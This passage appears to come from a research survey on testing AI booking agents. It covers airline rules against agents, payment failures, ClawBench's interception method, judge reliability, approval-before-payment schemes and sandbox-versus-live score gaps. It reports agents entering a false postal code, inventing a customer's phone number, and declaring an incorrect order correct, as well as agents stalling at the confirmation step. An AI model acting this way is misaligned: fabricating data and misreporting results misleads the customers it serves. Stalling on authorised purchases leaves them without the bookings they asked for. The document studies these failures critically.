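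The new rule is in United's contract of carriage, the terms passengers accept when they buy a ticket. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, quotes the clause, which prohibits using AI agents to make, change or service a ticket or to buy anything else. The definition of an agent includes AI-enabled browsers and software that only searches for flights, and it applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". The Lisbon booking would therefore break the rule even if the couple confirmed the flight.

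United Airlines' own announcement, *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), sounds narrower because it refers to "unauthorized, third-party personal AI agents or assistants", which leaves room for agents that the airline approves. The restrictions cover United's website and app as well as bookings through travel agencies and comparison services. United says it imposed them because customers who share passwords with an agent may expose sensitive data, and because agents may make unintended purchases or break federal rules. At check-in, for example, a person has to confirm that the bags contain no banned items. Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, also reports a commercial motive: United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, does not want a new intermediary between the airline and its customers.

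An agent could pass every booking task on FlyUnified, REAL's copy of United's website, and still have no permission to book on the real site. Permission is also separate from technical access. Bot detection may block an agent that the site's owner would have accepted, or it may let a prohibited agent through to receive a confirmation number. Cross reports that United reserves the right to cancel reservations that break the rule, so a judge that checks only as far as the confirmation page could count a booking as a success even if the airline later cancels it. If the cheapest flight to Lisbon were on United, the agent should tell the couple about the rule and either suggest another airline or let them book the flight themselves.

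Such rules vary between companies and can change quickly. United says it will keep evaluating how AI assistants interact with its services. The law is also unsettled. In August 2026, according to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, a US appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its users' accounts. A test of live booking therefore needs a dated record of each site's terms.

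Researchers could test agents without breaking such rules by working with sites that have agreed to admit them, which *Avenir-Web* suggests as future work. They could then measure planning and navigation on real pages with fewer blocked runs. However, the scores would apply only to sites that admit agents, which may not include a traveller's preferred airline.

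## Submitting the booking: payment, confirmation and irreversible actions

Once the agent has gained access to a site and found a suitable offer, it still has to buy it. Until it submits the booking, it can reload a page or start again with little harm. After that, the payment may have gone through, and a mistake can cost the couple a non-refundable fare.

Planning tests such as TravelPlanner, Trip+ and TREK end before the agent submits a booking, so it never faces a refused order or a declined card. On a replica site such as REAL's FlyUnified, an agent's card is declined only if the designers programmed the site to decline it.

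### After the last click

When the agent clicks "Pay", the browser sends the chosen offer, the travellers' names and the payment details to the seller's server. The server checks the offer, requests authorisation for the payment from the card's bank and places the order with the airline or hotel. If the airline or hotel confirms, the seller returns a booking reference. The sequence of these steps varies between sellers, and any step can fail even if the agent did everything correctly.

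| What the agent sees | What may have happened | What a careful agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A message that the bank declined the card | Normally, no booking exists | Tells the couple, and tries another card only with their permission |
| An error page, or no reply | The booking may or may not exist | Looks for the booking before trying again |
| Two confirmations | The seller accepted the same order twice | Asks which one to keep and cancels the other while that is still free |
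| Flights confirmed, hotel refused | The couple have half a trip | Looks for another hotel within its instructions, and asks before spending more or cancelling |

A declined card is usually the simplest case because the outcome is clear. The bank may only need the cardholder to approve the payment in its app, which the agent can't do. Repeated attempts can look like fraud to the bank, so the agent should report the first refusal instead of retrying.

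A timeout is harder to handle because the screen looks the same whether the order never reached the seller or the seller accepted it and the reply was lost. Suppose the order has gone through in half of such cases, and the agent is buying a non-refundable hotel stay for $1,250. If it immediately orders again and the second order succeeds, the expected waste is 0.5 × $1,250 = $625. If it gives up and reports a failure, there is a 50% chance that the customer has a room booked without knowing it, and they may then book another. Checking the inbox and the site's list of bookings takes a minute or two, but a new booking can take time to appear, so an empty list doesn't immediately show that the order failed.

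The best response to an error depends on the stage of the task. Refreshing the page helped the WebVoyager agent recover from errors in WAREX, and it is harmless when the agent is only reading, but on a payment page it could place the order twice.

Software that orders directly from a seller can often avoid duplicates by attaching a unique code, known as an idempotency key, to each order. If the same code arrives twice, the server returns the first result instead of placing a second order. An agent clicking buttons in a browser usually can't add one and has to rely on the site to recognise a repeat. The site may not recognise a duplicate if the agent starts again from the search page, or if two people travelling together each ask their own agent to book the trip.

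### Half-completed trips

The Lisbon trip requires at least two orders because no single transaction covers both the airline and the hotel. Suppose each order has a 5% chance of refusal, independently of the other. If the agent submits both at once, the chance that exactly one succeeds is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. If it submits the second order only after the first is confirmed, that chance falls to 0.95 × 0.05, or about 4.8%.

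The order of the purchases also matters. If the agent first books a hotel with free cancellation and the airline then refuses the flights, it can cancel the hotel at no cost. If it first buys non-refundable flights for $1,700 and the hotel then refuses the booking, it has $1,300 left for another hotel. If the cheapest remaining hotel costs $1,350, the couple must either exceed their budget or lose the fare. Refundable rooms often cost more, so the agent needs instructions from the couple on whether to pay extra for one.

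Software engineers call an action that undoes an earlier one a compensating action. Cancelling a hotel booking is an example, but it may not fully undo the booking if the hotel keeps a fee or refunds the money weeks later. A program that grades only the itinerary would give an agent the same score whether or not it booked in the safe order.

### How ClawBench tests real sites without placing orders

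ClawBench, released in April 2026 and later revised, has 153 write tasks on 144 live sites, including purchases, reservations, job applications and insurance quotes. Zhang and colleagues began with websites that participants regularly used. A person completed each task in the recording environment the agents would use, which gave the researchers a reference run and the details of the final request.

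A browser extension and a monitoring program then watch the agent's outgoing traffic. When a request matches the address pattern and type recorded for the final step, the software saves its contents and blocks it. Everything before that goes through, so the agent encounters real pages, logins and error messages. In the human reference runs, the software blocked the final request every time and never blocked ordinary navigation. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether earlier requests had caused harm. Of 177,687 that could in principle have changed something on a server, 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", and a manual inspection found that none of the 464 had caused an irreversible action.

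Each agent has 30 minutes to act for a fictional customer, Alex Green of Toronto, with access to Green's personal details, a working email account and a fake credit card. The software records a video of the session, a screenshot for each step, the web traffic, the agent's messages, and its clicks and keystrokes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares these recordings with the human run and returns a pass or a fail. The agent may take a different route if it reaches an equivalent result.

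The table gives the results for the eight models in the revised paper, all running in the same harness, OpenClaw. The travel column shows how many of 13 travel tasks each model completed, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | All tasks | Travel tasks completed | Median time per run | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 3 | 10 minutes | $7.51 |
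| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 4 | 10 minutes | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 0 | 29 minutes | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 4 | 12 minutes | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 1 | 10 minutes | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 2 | 16 minutes | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 1 | 3 minutes | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0 | 8 minutes | $0.11 |

Sixty-eight of the 153 tasks were not solved by any of the eight models, and no task was solved by all of them. The human reference runs took a median of about four and a half minutes. The travel counts are too small to rank the models, and a finer breakdown in the paper's appendix lists two solved travel tasks for Gemini 3 Flash instead of four.

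GPT-5.4's low score is a poor measure of its ability to book, because it sent no web requests in at least half of its runs. Its median run contained only four tool calls. In one longer run, it tried to create a meeting poll on the scheduling site Doodle, couldn't operate the calendar, and offered to switch to a different site. GLM-5, by contrast, reached the 30-minute limit in 69 runs.

### What counts as a pass

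Zhang and colleagues had people judge all 153 runs for two of the models. The human and automatic verdicts agreed on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. These percentages mean very different things when one model passes often and the other rarely does.

For GPT-5.4, the automatic judge passed 10 runs, people passed 13, and the verdicts differed on 23. Those totals can produce 23 disagreements only if no run passed both (10 + 13 = 23). If the published figures are right, people rejected every GPT-5.4 run that the automatic judge accepted. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with people 91.5% of the time. The figures for Sonnet are much more reassuring. The judge passed 51 runs, people passed 53, and 47 runs passed both. The total for Sonnet is therefore probably about right, even though the same model acted as judge.

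The rules also allow a pass without a blocked final request. If a site requires a phone number for verification, an agent can pass by completing everything before that step. If payment is required, the judge is told that the fake card will fail and that the agent only has to try it. The eight models' scores add up to about 215 passes, but only 111 of the 1,224 runs triggered the interceptor. At least 104 passes therefore depend on the judge's view that the agent had gone far enough.

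Two of the published cases show how difficult that judgment can be. In one, Qwen 3.5 requested car insurance quotes for Green on Insurify, a US service. The site rejected Green's Toronto postal code, so the agent entered a New York one and passed. In the other, a charity task, Sonnet passed although it had invented a phone number for Green. If an agent did that when booking a flight, the airline would send any cancellation notice to the wrong number.

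The judge can also be too strict. A DoorDash task asked for a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets. Sonnet chose the 20-piece item, and the judge faulted this choice because the human had ordered two boxes of ten. The run still deserved to fail because the agent never completed the checkout. The agent had nevertheless declared that both items were correct, so its report would have been a poor substitute for checking the order.

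### Runs that stopped at the confirmation step

Zhang and colleagues sorted the 1,224 runs by the furthest stage each reached. For six of the eight models, many failures ended at the final confirmation step, where the agent could have submitted the order or form but did not. They also read 26 of Sonnet's failures closely. In seven, the agent stopped before submitting, in eight, bot detection blocked it, and in five, it got stuck at a login or sign-up page.

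They call this "last-mile hesitation". Sonnet's failed runs contained a median of 120 tool calls, against 64 for its successful ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain the problem for that model. The agents had full authority to act for Green and instructions not to ask for confirmation. Models trained to be careful with purchases may still stop at a payment button, but a record of clicks doesn't show why an agent stopped.

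In at least one of the seven cases, the test software may have cut the agent off. Sonnet was buying a cleanser and a serum from the shop Soko Glam. It put both in the basket, went to the checkout and entered an email address and a name. The recording ends after 173 seconds, while the agent is typing the street address. The shop's page had sent an automatic request with the address still blank, and the interceptor had matched it. An interception is one of the events that end a run, so the case is weak evidence of hesitation, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a failure to commit.

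The finding also needs care when applied to products, because ClawBench fails an agent that fills in everything correctly and then asks "Shall I pay $1,700?" The couple booking the Lisbon trip may want the agent to ask. A test for deployed use would have to distinguish between agents that stop and ask, agents that stop without explanation, and agents that pay without permission.

### What interception hides

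Blocking the final request keeps the test safe, but it also means the seller never responds. Neither the agent nor the judge finds out if someone else took the last room a second earlier, if the bank would have declined the card, or if the server would have accepted the order and then lost the connection. ClawBench can show that an agent sent a good order, but not that a booking would have followed or that the agent would have handled a failure.

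For that reason, even with a perfect judge, the score would overestimate confirmed bookings whenever sellers refuse some correct orders. If sellers refused 10% of them and the agent never recovered, a score of 33.3% would correspond to confirmed bookings on 30% of tasks. The score can also be too low, because real sites often reject a form with a missing field and tell the customer what to fix. An agent whose incomplete request triggers the interceptor may not get the chance to correct it.

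ClawBench excludes tasks that require an identity document or a code sent by phone, paid subscriptions, and payments for which Zhang and colleagues could not find a safe point to intercept. They also required that blocking one final request be enough to prevent any irreversible effect. The Lisbon trip would break that rule because it involves separate flight and hotel orders, and blocking only the hotel order would leave the couple with real flights. ClawBench therefore can't include the half-completed trips described above without a different safety method.

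### Reaching the right request with the wrong contents

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues released a second version with 130 newer tasks and two separate scores. The first is the share of tasks in which the agent's final request matched the expected address and format. The second, which the team calls the reward, also requires a language model to confirm that the request's contents fulfil the customer's instruction. The table gives the leading results the team published on 11 May 2026.

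| Model and harness | Reached the right request | Also had confirmed contents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, Hermes | 48.5% (63 tasks) | 18.5% (24 tasks) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Hermes | 43.8% (57 tasks) | 10.0% (13 tasks) |
| Owl Alpha, Hermes | 14.6% (19 tasks) | 4.6% (6 tasks) |
| GLM-5.1, OpenClaw | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.1 reached submission in 63 tasks, nearly half the total, but the judge confirmed the contents of only 24 of those submissions. A test that counted a success whenever the agent reached the checkout endpoint would have reported a success rate more than two and a half times as high.

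In one of the original tasks, the agent has to order one Pad Thai on Uber Eats for delivery to Green's home, with the note "no peanuts". According to Zhang and colleagues, the agent passes only if it reaches the final checkout step with exactly one Pad Thai, the right address and the note. If the agent leaves out the note, Uber Eats would still have no reason to reject the order. A flight to Lisbon on 14 June would likewise pass all the airline's checks, although the couple asked for May.

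Some of the remaining 39 GLM-5.1 submissions may have been correct. The second judge receives the instruction and the intercepted request, and Zhang and colleagues allow it to return no verdict. Some requests may contain only a basket number, which reveals little about the items inside. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also the default judge, so it may have graded its own submissions.

GLM-5.1's zero in OpenClaw looks more like a technical problem than a measure of the model, since the older GLM-5 completed 24.2% of the original tasks in that harness. A leaderboard page from the same month credits figures identical to the top result to Owl Alpha in OpenClaw, but the team's dated change log lists GLM-5.1 in Hermes, so that attribution is probably correct. All the models in both versions date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

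### Approval before payment

Companies that sell travel through AI assistants have to decide whether the assistant or the traveller submits the booking. The most cautious arrangement leaves this step to the traveller. *easyJet Launches Flight and Holiday Search in ChatGPT* (Adams, 2026) describes a service that shows live fares and package holidays in the chat but sends customers to easyJet's own websites to book, so the assistant can still recommend a poor flight but can't buy it.

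At the other end, the traveller sets limits in advance and the agent buys within them. eDreams ODIGEO, an online travel company, announced in July 2026 that it was working with Visa to allow such purchases. Visa's system helps the company recognise verified agents. In the Lisbon example, a $3,000 limit would prevent an agent from overspending but not from booking the wrong week for $2,900.

A third arrangement asks the traveller to approve each specific purchase. On 12 November 2026, Travelport, Mastercard, the travel assistant Booked AI and the payments company Basis Theory announced that an agent had bought a real airline ticket this way. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) gives the sequence:

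1. Booked AI's agent retrieved live offers from a major airline through Travelport's booking platform, TripServices.
2. The user reviewed the flight and fare in a chat and approved that booking and that amount.
3. Mastercard's system linked the approval to the transaction, so that it could compare the payment with what the user had agreed to.
4. The agent started the payment with a token, a code that stands in for the card number. Basis Theory kept the number itself in a secure store, and the agent never saw it.
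5. After the payment was authorised, Travelport and the airline's own systems completed the order and issued the ticket.

If the transaction doesn't match the approval, the payment does not go ahead, and any further purchase needs a new approval. These rules would prevent several of the errors in ClawBench from becoming charges. If the user approved a flight on 14 May and the agent ordered one on 14 June, the mismatch should stop the payment, provided that the approval includes the date. Requiring a new approval for each purchase should also help prevent duplicate orders.

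The check compares the order with what the user approved, which may differ from what the user asked for. If the agent misreads the request and shows a flight in the wrong month, and the user agrees without noticing, the order matches the approval and the payment proceeds. A useful approval screen therefore has to show the details people care about, such as names, dates, airports, the full price and the cancellation terms. The check also comes before ticketing, so it doesn't by itself settle what happens if the payment succeeds but the airline fails to issue the ticket.

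The four companies presented the purchase as a demonstration, not a public launch. They didn't name the airline, the flight or the price, or give a date for commercial service. One completed purchase shows that the steps can work together but not how often they do, so it doesn't establish the consistent, reliable performance at scale that Travelport advertises for TripServices. *Mastercard and Trip.com add agentic commerce in travel* (Gibson, 2026) describes another demonstration, which covers searching, booking and paying through Trip.com's assistant, TripGenie.

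Trips with several parts make approval more complicated. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Glenn Fogel, the chief executive of Booking Holdings, imagined an assistant warning a traveller that a flight to Aspen would probably not get there and suggesting a drive. After a single "yes", it would rebook the trip, obtain a refund for the cancelled leg and order a rental car. That one approval covers three actions that can fail separately. If the car company refuses after the agent has cancelled the flight, the traveller has neither a flight nor a car. The agent could reduce this risk by securing the car before it cancels anything.

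Booking Holdings is backing Lola, a service launched on 29 September 2026 that lets customers book in a conversation. *Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent* (Dent, 2026) lists trips, concert tickets and restaurants among the things it can book. That headline attributes Lola to Booking.com, but Skift describes it as a startup led by Steve Hafner and Paul English, the founders of the travel search company Kayak. *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (24matins, 2026) reports that Lola shows current prices and availability in the chat and has free and paid versions. The same article warns that AI agents still make booking errors and give inaccurate confirmations. A message in the chat does not prove that the supplier has accepted the order, so travellers using any such service would be wise to check for the booking on the airline's or hotel's own site.

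A flight can also be disrupted after the booking is confirmed. Andrew Jordan, Travelport's chief technology officer, told Mills that delays and rerouted flights are the hardest part of managing trips with AI. When an airline cancels a flight with 200 passengers, some need new flights and others need partial refunds, possibly in several currencies, and refund mistakes can bring regulatory penalties. If the couple's flight to Lisbon were cancelled, they would have to approve a new fare and pursue a refund, and their hotel would still expect them on 14 May.

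## What comparisons of sandbox and live results have found

A researcher could isolate the effect of freezing a website by running the same agent and harness on the same tasks, both on the live site and on a copy made that day, and having the same judge score all the runs. Any difference beyond the usual variation between runs would then come from the environment. None of the comparisons below controls all of these factors, but several are still informative if the reader accounts for what else changed.

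### Two live benchmarks that disagree

The best-known drop in web agents' scores is between WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, which both use real public websites, so it isn't evidence of a gap between sandboxes and live sites. The developers of Browser Use reported 89% on WebVoyager, and OpenAI reported 87% for its agent Operator. When Xue and colleagues ran both agents on Online-Mind2Web, people judged 30.0% of Browser Use's runs and 61.3% of Operator's to be successful, drops of 59 and 26 percentage points.

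The tasks account for much of the difference. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed one query into Google and looked for the answer on a linked page, without using the site any further. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web. The agent was the same, so harder tasks probably explain most of this 29-point difference (margin of error about 13 points). In the main experiment, Xue and colleagues also told the agents not to use Google Search, which ruled out this shortcut.

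Scores also depend on how runs are judged. WebVoyager's automatic judge matched human judgments on only 74% to 79% of runs, depending on which language model it used. It relies partly on the agent's final answer, so a false report of success can lead it to mark a failed run as successful. According to Akkil and colleagues, the developers of Browser Use manually checked the runs that their program had marked as failed or uncertain, but not those it had marked as successful, so their corrections could only raise the score. The developers also dropped 55 tasks as impossible. If all 55 had counted as failures, the score would have been 81%, so dropping them added at most eight points.

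The choice of judge can change a score even when the runs are identical. Under Xue and colleagues' own automatic judge, Browser Use scored 40.1% when the judge used GPT-4o and 26.0% when the judge used o4-mini. Operator scored 71.8% and 58.3%, respectively.

Akkil and colleagues retested Operator on a revised version of WebVoyager with 535 tasks. They removed questions that a model could answer from memory, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres, and specified which website the agent had to use. They set every date a fixed number of days ahead, which kept the difficulty steady. People could step in only to solve a CAPTCHA, and the agent could make a second attempt only after an outside fault, such as a site outage.

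Operator succeeded on 68.6% of these tasks, about 18 points below OpenAI's figure. Akkil and colleagues could not establish how many tasks OpenAI had removed or how it had judged the runs, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from harder tasks, stricter judging or changes to the websites. A later WebVoyager result was also below OpenAI's figure. *WebHarbor* lists a score of 70.9% for a preview of the model behind Operator, measured by another team that excluded invalid runs.

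Success rates also varied widely between sites. Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com. With 35 tasks on each site, the true rate for Booking.com could plausibly be between about 21% and 51%. For someone planning a trip, that range is more relevant than the overall rate of 68.6%, although the tasks ask the agent to find hotels, not book them.

Judging can also make a sandbox score too low. Xue and colleagues reproduce results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of agents' runs with human verdicts. On WebArena's replica sites, human judges passed 55.1% of Claude 3.7's runs, but the benchmark's own grading program passed only 30.8%. The program also scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o (29.5% to 25.6%), while human judges scored GPT-4o higher (42.3% to 33.3%). The difference in judging could therefore hide or even reverse a real gap between program-graded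 sandbox runs and human-graded live runs.

### An early test on recorded and live pages

*WebCanvas* tested three models on 40 Mind2Web tasks, once on the benchmark's recorded pages and again on the live websites about a year later. One of the models, MindAct, had been trained on other Mind2Web recordings.

| Model | Tasks solved on recorded pages | Tasks solved live | Correct steps on recorded pages | Key steps reached live |
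|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 4 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 44.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4 | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 28.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 15.5% | 35.4% |

The paper says that the models' order on live sites was the opposite of their order in the recorded test. MindAct did fall from first place to last, but GPT-4 stayed ahead of GPT-3.5 on steps, and only one task separated the three models on live sites.

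The two GPT models scored higher on the live web than on recorded pages, even though the live web should have been harder. However, the scoring rules were different. On recorded pages, an agent had to choose the same action as the human demonstrator at every step. On live sites, it could take any route that passed through the "key nodes", the steps that every route to the goal must include. The higher live scores may therefore mean only that the second rule was fairer. MindAct's lower live score is consistent with overfitting to the recorded pages, but 40 tasks and three old models are not enough to establish that.

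### How WebHarbor's replicas were built

WebHarbor, from November 2026, offers a closer comparison because its sites are replicas of those that live benchmarks use. Its team started with WebVoyager's sites and tasks, then added Online-Mind2Web's sites with new tasks. The benchmark has 153 replicas and 3,518 tasks.

Nobody can copy all of Amazon, so the tasks determined how much of each site to build. A coding agent did most of the programming, in the following steps:

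1. The agent explores the real site in a browser, recording its pages, links, controls and images. It then builds a working copy with a database and user accounts.
2. It attempts every task on the copy. If a page, record or form is missing, it adds it and starts the task again.
3. It removes clues that give away the answer and adds at least five near misses per task, such as a hotel that meets every requirement except the price.
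4. It freezes the starting database, so that a reset restores the site exactly. A reset takes about seven seconds.

Human reviewers then worked through the tasks and compared each copy with the original. Most sites needed two or three rounds of review, each lasting one to two hours. In an early check of 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had functions that were broken or too simple.

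The finished tasks include 448 transactions and bookings, and about a third of all tasks require a login. On the copy of Airbnb, for example, an agent must log in and compare the two cheapest cultural tours in New York by price, minimum age and activity level. It then books the cheaper one for three people on the first available date and reports the confirmation code. Most live benchmarks can't offer such a complete booking task, but the copy has no other customers who could take the last places on the tour while the agent compares prices.

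When a sandbox includes only what its tasks require, an agent that explores beyond the expected routes may find less than it would on the original site. Static versions also replace some features, such as interactive maps and real-time displays.

### Scores on WebHarbor and the original sites

The WebHarbor team compared four agents' scores on live WebVoyager with their scores on the replicas of the same sites.

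| Agent | Live WebVoyager | Replicas of the same sites | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 |

All four models did better on the replicas, and their order stayed the same. The team attributes the higher scores to less interference from changed content and access restrictions. That is plausible, but access restrictions may not explain the difference for every model. Qwen3-VL-4B's live score of 52.6% also appears in another of the paper's tables, where it is attributed to an earlier study and excludes invalid runs, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA. If both tables report the same measurement, bot checks cannot explain that model's 10-point difference.

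The sites match, but the paper does not say the tasks were identical. The coding agents had instructions to reuse suitable WebVoyager tasks word for word and then add others, so the two sets probably overlap. Even a task with the same wording may differ in difficulty, because the team removed clues and added near misses. The judging probably differed too. Under the paper's general rules, a language model judges WebVoyager runs from screenshots and the final answer, while a program checks the answer and any changes to the site in WebHarbor runs.

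Another result suggests that the choice of tasks affects scores more than whether the site is a replica. WebHarbor has a separate test set of 306 tasks, with no more than two from each site. Apparently the same Qwen3-VL-4B model scored 19.7% on this set and 62.8% on the replicas of WebVoyager's sites. Both sets use replicas, yet the 43-point difference between them is about four times the difference between the replicas and the live sites.

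The matching order is some evidence that replicas can rank agents correctly. But four agents can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even if replica scores were unrelated to live performance, there would be a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of a perfect match. With six agents, the chance would be 1 in 720. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL-235B were also only 1.7 points apart on the replicas, so another run could easily have reversed their order and broken the match.

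The scores give much weaker support to a level claim. Suppose a developer knew both scores for the other three agents but only the replica score for GPT-5.1. Those three averaged 8.2 points higher on the replicas than on the live sites, so the developer might subtract 8.2 from GPT-5.1's 74.7% and predict a live score of 66.5%. Its live score was 55.9%, more than 10 points lower. The same method would predict 65.5% for Orchard-4B, whose live score was 74.1%.

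The next table shows what each of the four comparisons held constant.

| Comparison | Tasks | Sites | Harness | Judging | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported WebVoyager scores and Online-Mind2Web, both live | Different | Mostly different | Same products, with Google Search ruled out in the second test | Different | Different |
| OpenAI's WebVoyager score and the re-run by Akkil and colleagues, both live | Revised | Largely the same | Same product | OpenAI's method unknown | Different |
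| WebCanvas, recorded and live | Same | Same, but a year older | Unclear | Different | About a year apart |
| WebHarbor, live and replica | Probably overlapping | Originals and copies | Unclear | Probably different | Unclear |

### Training on replicas and in simulated search

Agents can learn skills in a frozen environment that help them on live sites. The WebHarbor team took a small model that had already learned from example runs and trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that succeeds. The reinforcement learning took place entirely on replicas, using 2,288 tasks on 123 of them, and left out all 15 WebVoyager sites.

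OpenWebRL-4B is a useful comparison because it started from the same model and used the same training method on live websites. In this table, the live scores exclude invalid runs, and a program judged the replica runs.

| Model | WebVoyager, live | Online-Mind2Web, live | WebHarbor's 306 test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 60.2% | 47.0% | 29.1% |
| OpenWebRL-4B, trained on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 19.7% |
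| WebHarbor-4B, trained on replicas | 81.2% | 70.4% | 30.0% |

On both live benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, WebHarbor-4B did better than the model trained on live sites. Its 81.2% on WebVoyager is the more impressive result, because its training included no copies of that benchmark's sites. The training did include copies of many Online-Mind2Web sites, although the tasks were different.

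The size of the improvement is less certain because the live scores of the other two models come from an earlier study, and the websites may have changed in between. WebHarbor-4B scored about 23 points higher than its starting model on Online-Mind2Web. In a fairer comparison, limited to 128 read tasks that were valid for all three agents, the difference was still a substantial 15.1 points.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) replaces the environment with a language model. When an agent submits a search query, this model writes the page of results. The researchers used it to invent 1,000 fictional worlds for training search agents. One contained a ranking of the 2029 smartphone market, with real brands and made-up phones. The agent could not answer from memory, so it had to search.

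The researchers then tested the agent on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that involve collecting tables of facts from the real web. Its score for individual facts rose from 34.0 to 50.3 out of 100 after simulated training, while the same starting model reached 45.6 after training with a live search engine. The researchers describe the simulated training as matching or slightly exceeding the live training over the first 60 steps, so the final difference probably reflects a modest advantage.

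The two kinds of training also had different effects on how many pages the agent opened. The simulated search results were designed to omit part of the answer, and the agent trained on them went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to about 4.0. Real search results often contained enough information by themselves, and the agent trained on them came to open only about 1.5.

The simulator was useful even though it imitated a search engine poorly. The researchers rated several language models on how closely they could reproduce the responses of real environments, and every model did worst on search. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the highest search score, 37.8 out of 100.

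In a separate experiment with software tools, practice in an ordinary simulation slightly lowered an agent's success rate, from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the researchers had the simulator introduce specific difficulties, such as errors and incomplete replies, the rate rose to 36.1%. The benefit seems to have come more from practice with those difficulties than from accurate simulation.

### Why better training does not validate a score

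An environment can be good for training and still give misleading scores. WebHarbor's training method compares five attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than average. It ignores any task on which all five attempts receive the same reward. This method needs better attempts to earn higher rewards, but it doesn't need the overall success rate to be realistic.

A live hotel site might accept only one of an agent's five booking attempts, while an easier replica accepts three. The agent may still learn from its successes on the replica to check dates and fill in the right fields, but the replica's 60% success rate would be three times the live rate of 20%.

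Training on live sites raised OpenWebRL-4B's score by 13.9 points on WebVoyager and 20.0 points on Online-Mind2Web. On WebHarbor's test set, which uses replicas of websites, the trained model scored 9.4 points lower than its starting model. It also scored lower than its starting model on WebArena, another set of replicas. A developer who used either set to choose between the two models would have picked the one that did worse on live sites.

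The two kinds of test may measure different abilities. The two live benchmarks consist mostly of read tasks, while many of WebHarbor's tasks require a login or a change to the site. Live training on searches could make an agent better at read tasks and worse at tasks like WebHarbor's. Even a large lead on replicas may not carry over to live tasks of another kind. Replicas do not always produce higher scores, since WebHarbor-4B scored 81.2% on live WebVoyager and 30.0% on the replica test.

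To measure how well sandbox scores predict live scores, researchers need both for many agents on comparable tasks. A training experiment instead shows that one agent improved, which is evidence about the training.

### Simulated users

An agent's score can also depend on which language model plays the user. The 9-point variation that Caban cites comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench and changed only the model playing the customer.

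| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The first and last rows differ by more than repeated runs do. A reader who didn't know that the customer had changed might easily have taken the difference for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues also had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks. The agent had already attempted each task five times with a simulated customer, and they chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent's average success rate was 45.2%.

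Larger errors cancelled out in that average. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs (60%), it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

The way the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the first difference. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A set of tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times will therefore include some that it can sometimes do.

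The agent also succeeded more often in conversations with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than in those with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), so a single simulated customer cannot represent both groups.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study that included airline bookings. The researchers recruited 451 people for τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative and tended to give all their information at once. When the agent made a mistake, they often changed course without complaint. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this behavior makes the tasks easier and inflates success rates.

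In the Lisbon example, a simulated couple might state their dates and $3,000 budget in the first message, while a real couple might mention the budget only after the agent has suggested an expensive hotel.

The agent's success rates with the better simulators were fairly close to its rates with people. For the closest simulator listed, the gap averaged about 10 percentage points across levels of difficulty, compared with about 8 points between separate groups of people. The participants were acting out written instructions, so even the human results may not reflect how customers behave when their own money is at stake.

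Newer models' scores can still depend on the simulated user. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the same GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the simulated user. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, and on airline tasks the highest and lowest scores were 0.28 apart. When the simulated user made the uncommon error of departing from its assigned goal, the agent's pass rate fell by about 51 points on average.

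An agent's score can also stay the same when the simulated user is worse. On telephone-service tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with each of two simulated users, although one was rated much lower for how well it played its part.

### Current models on replicas and live sites

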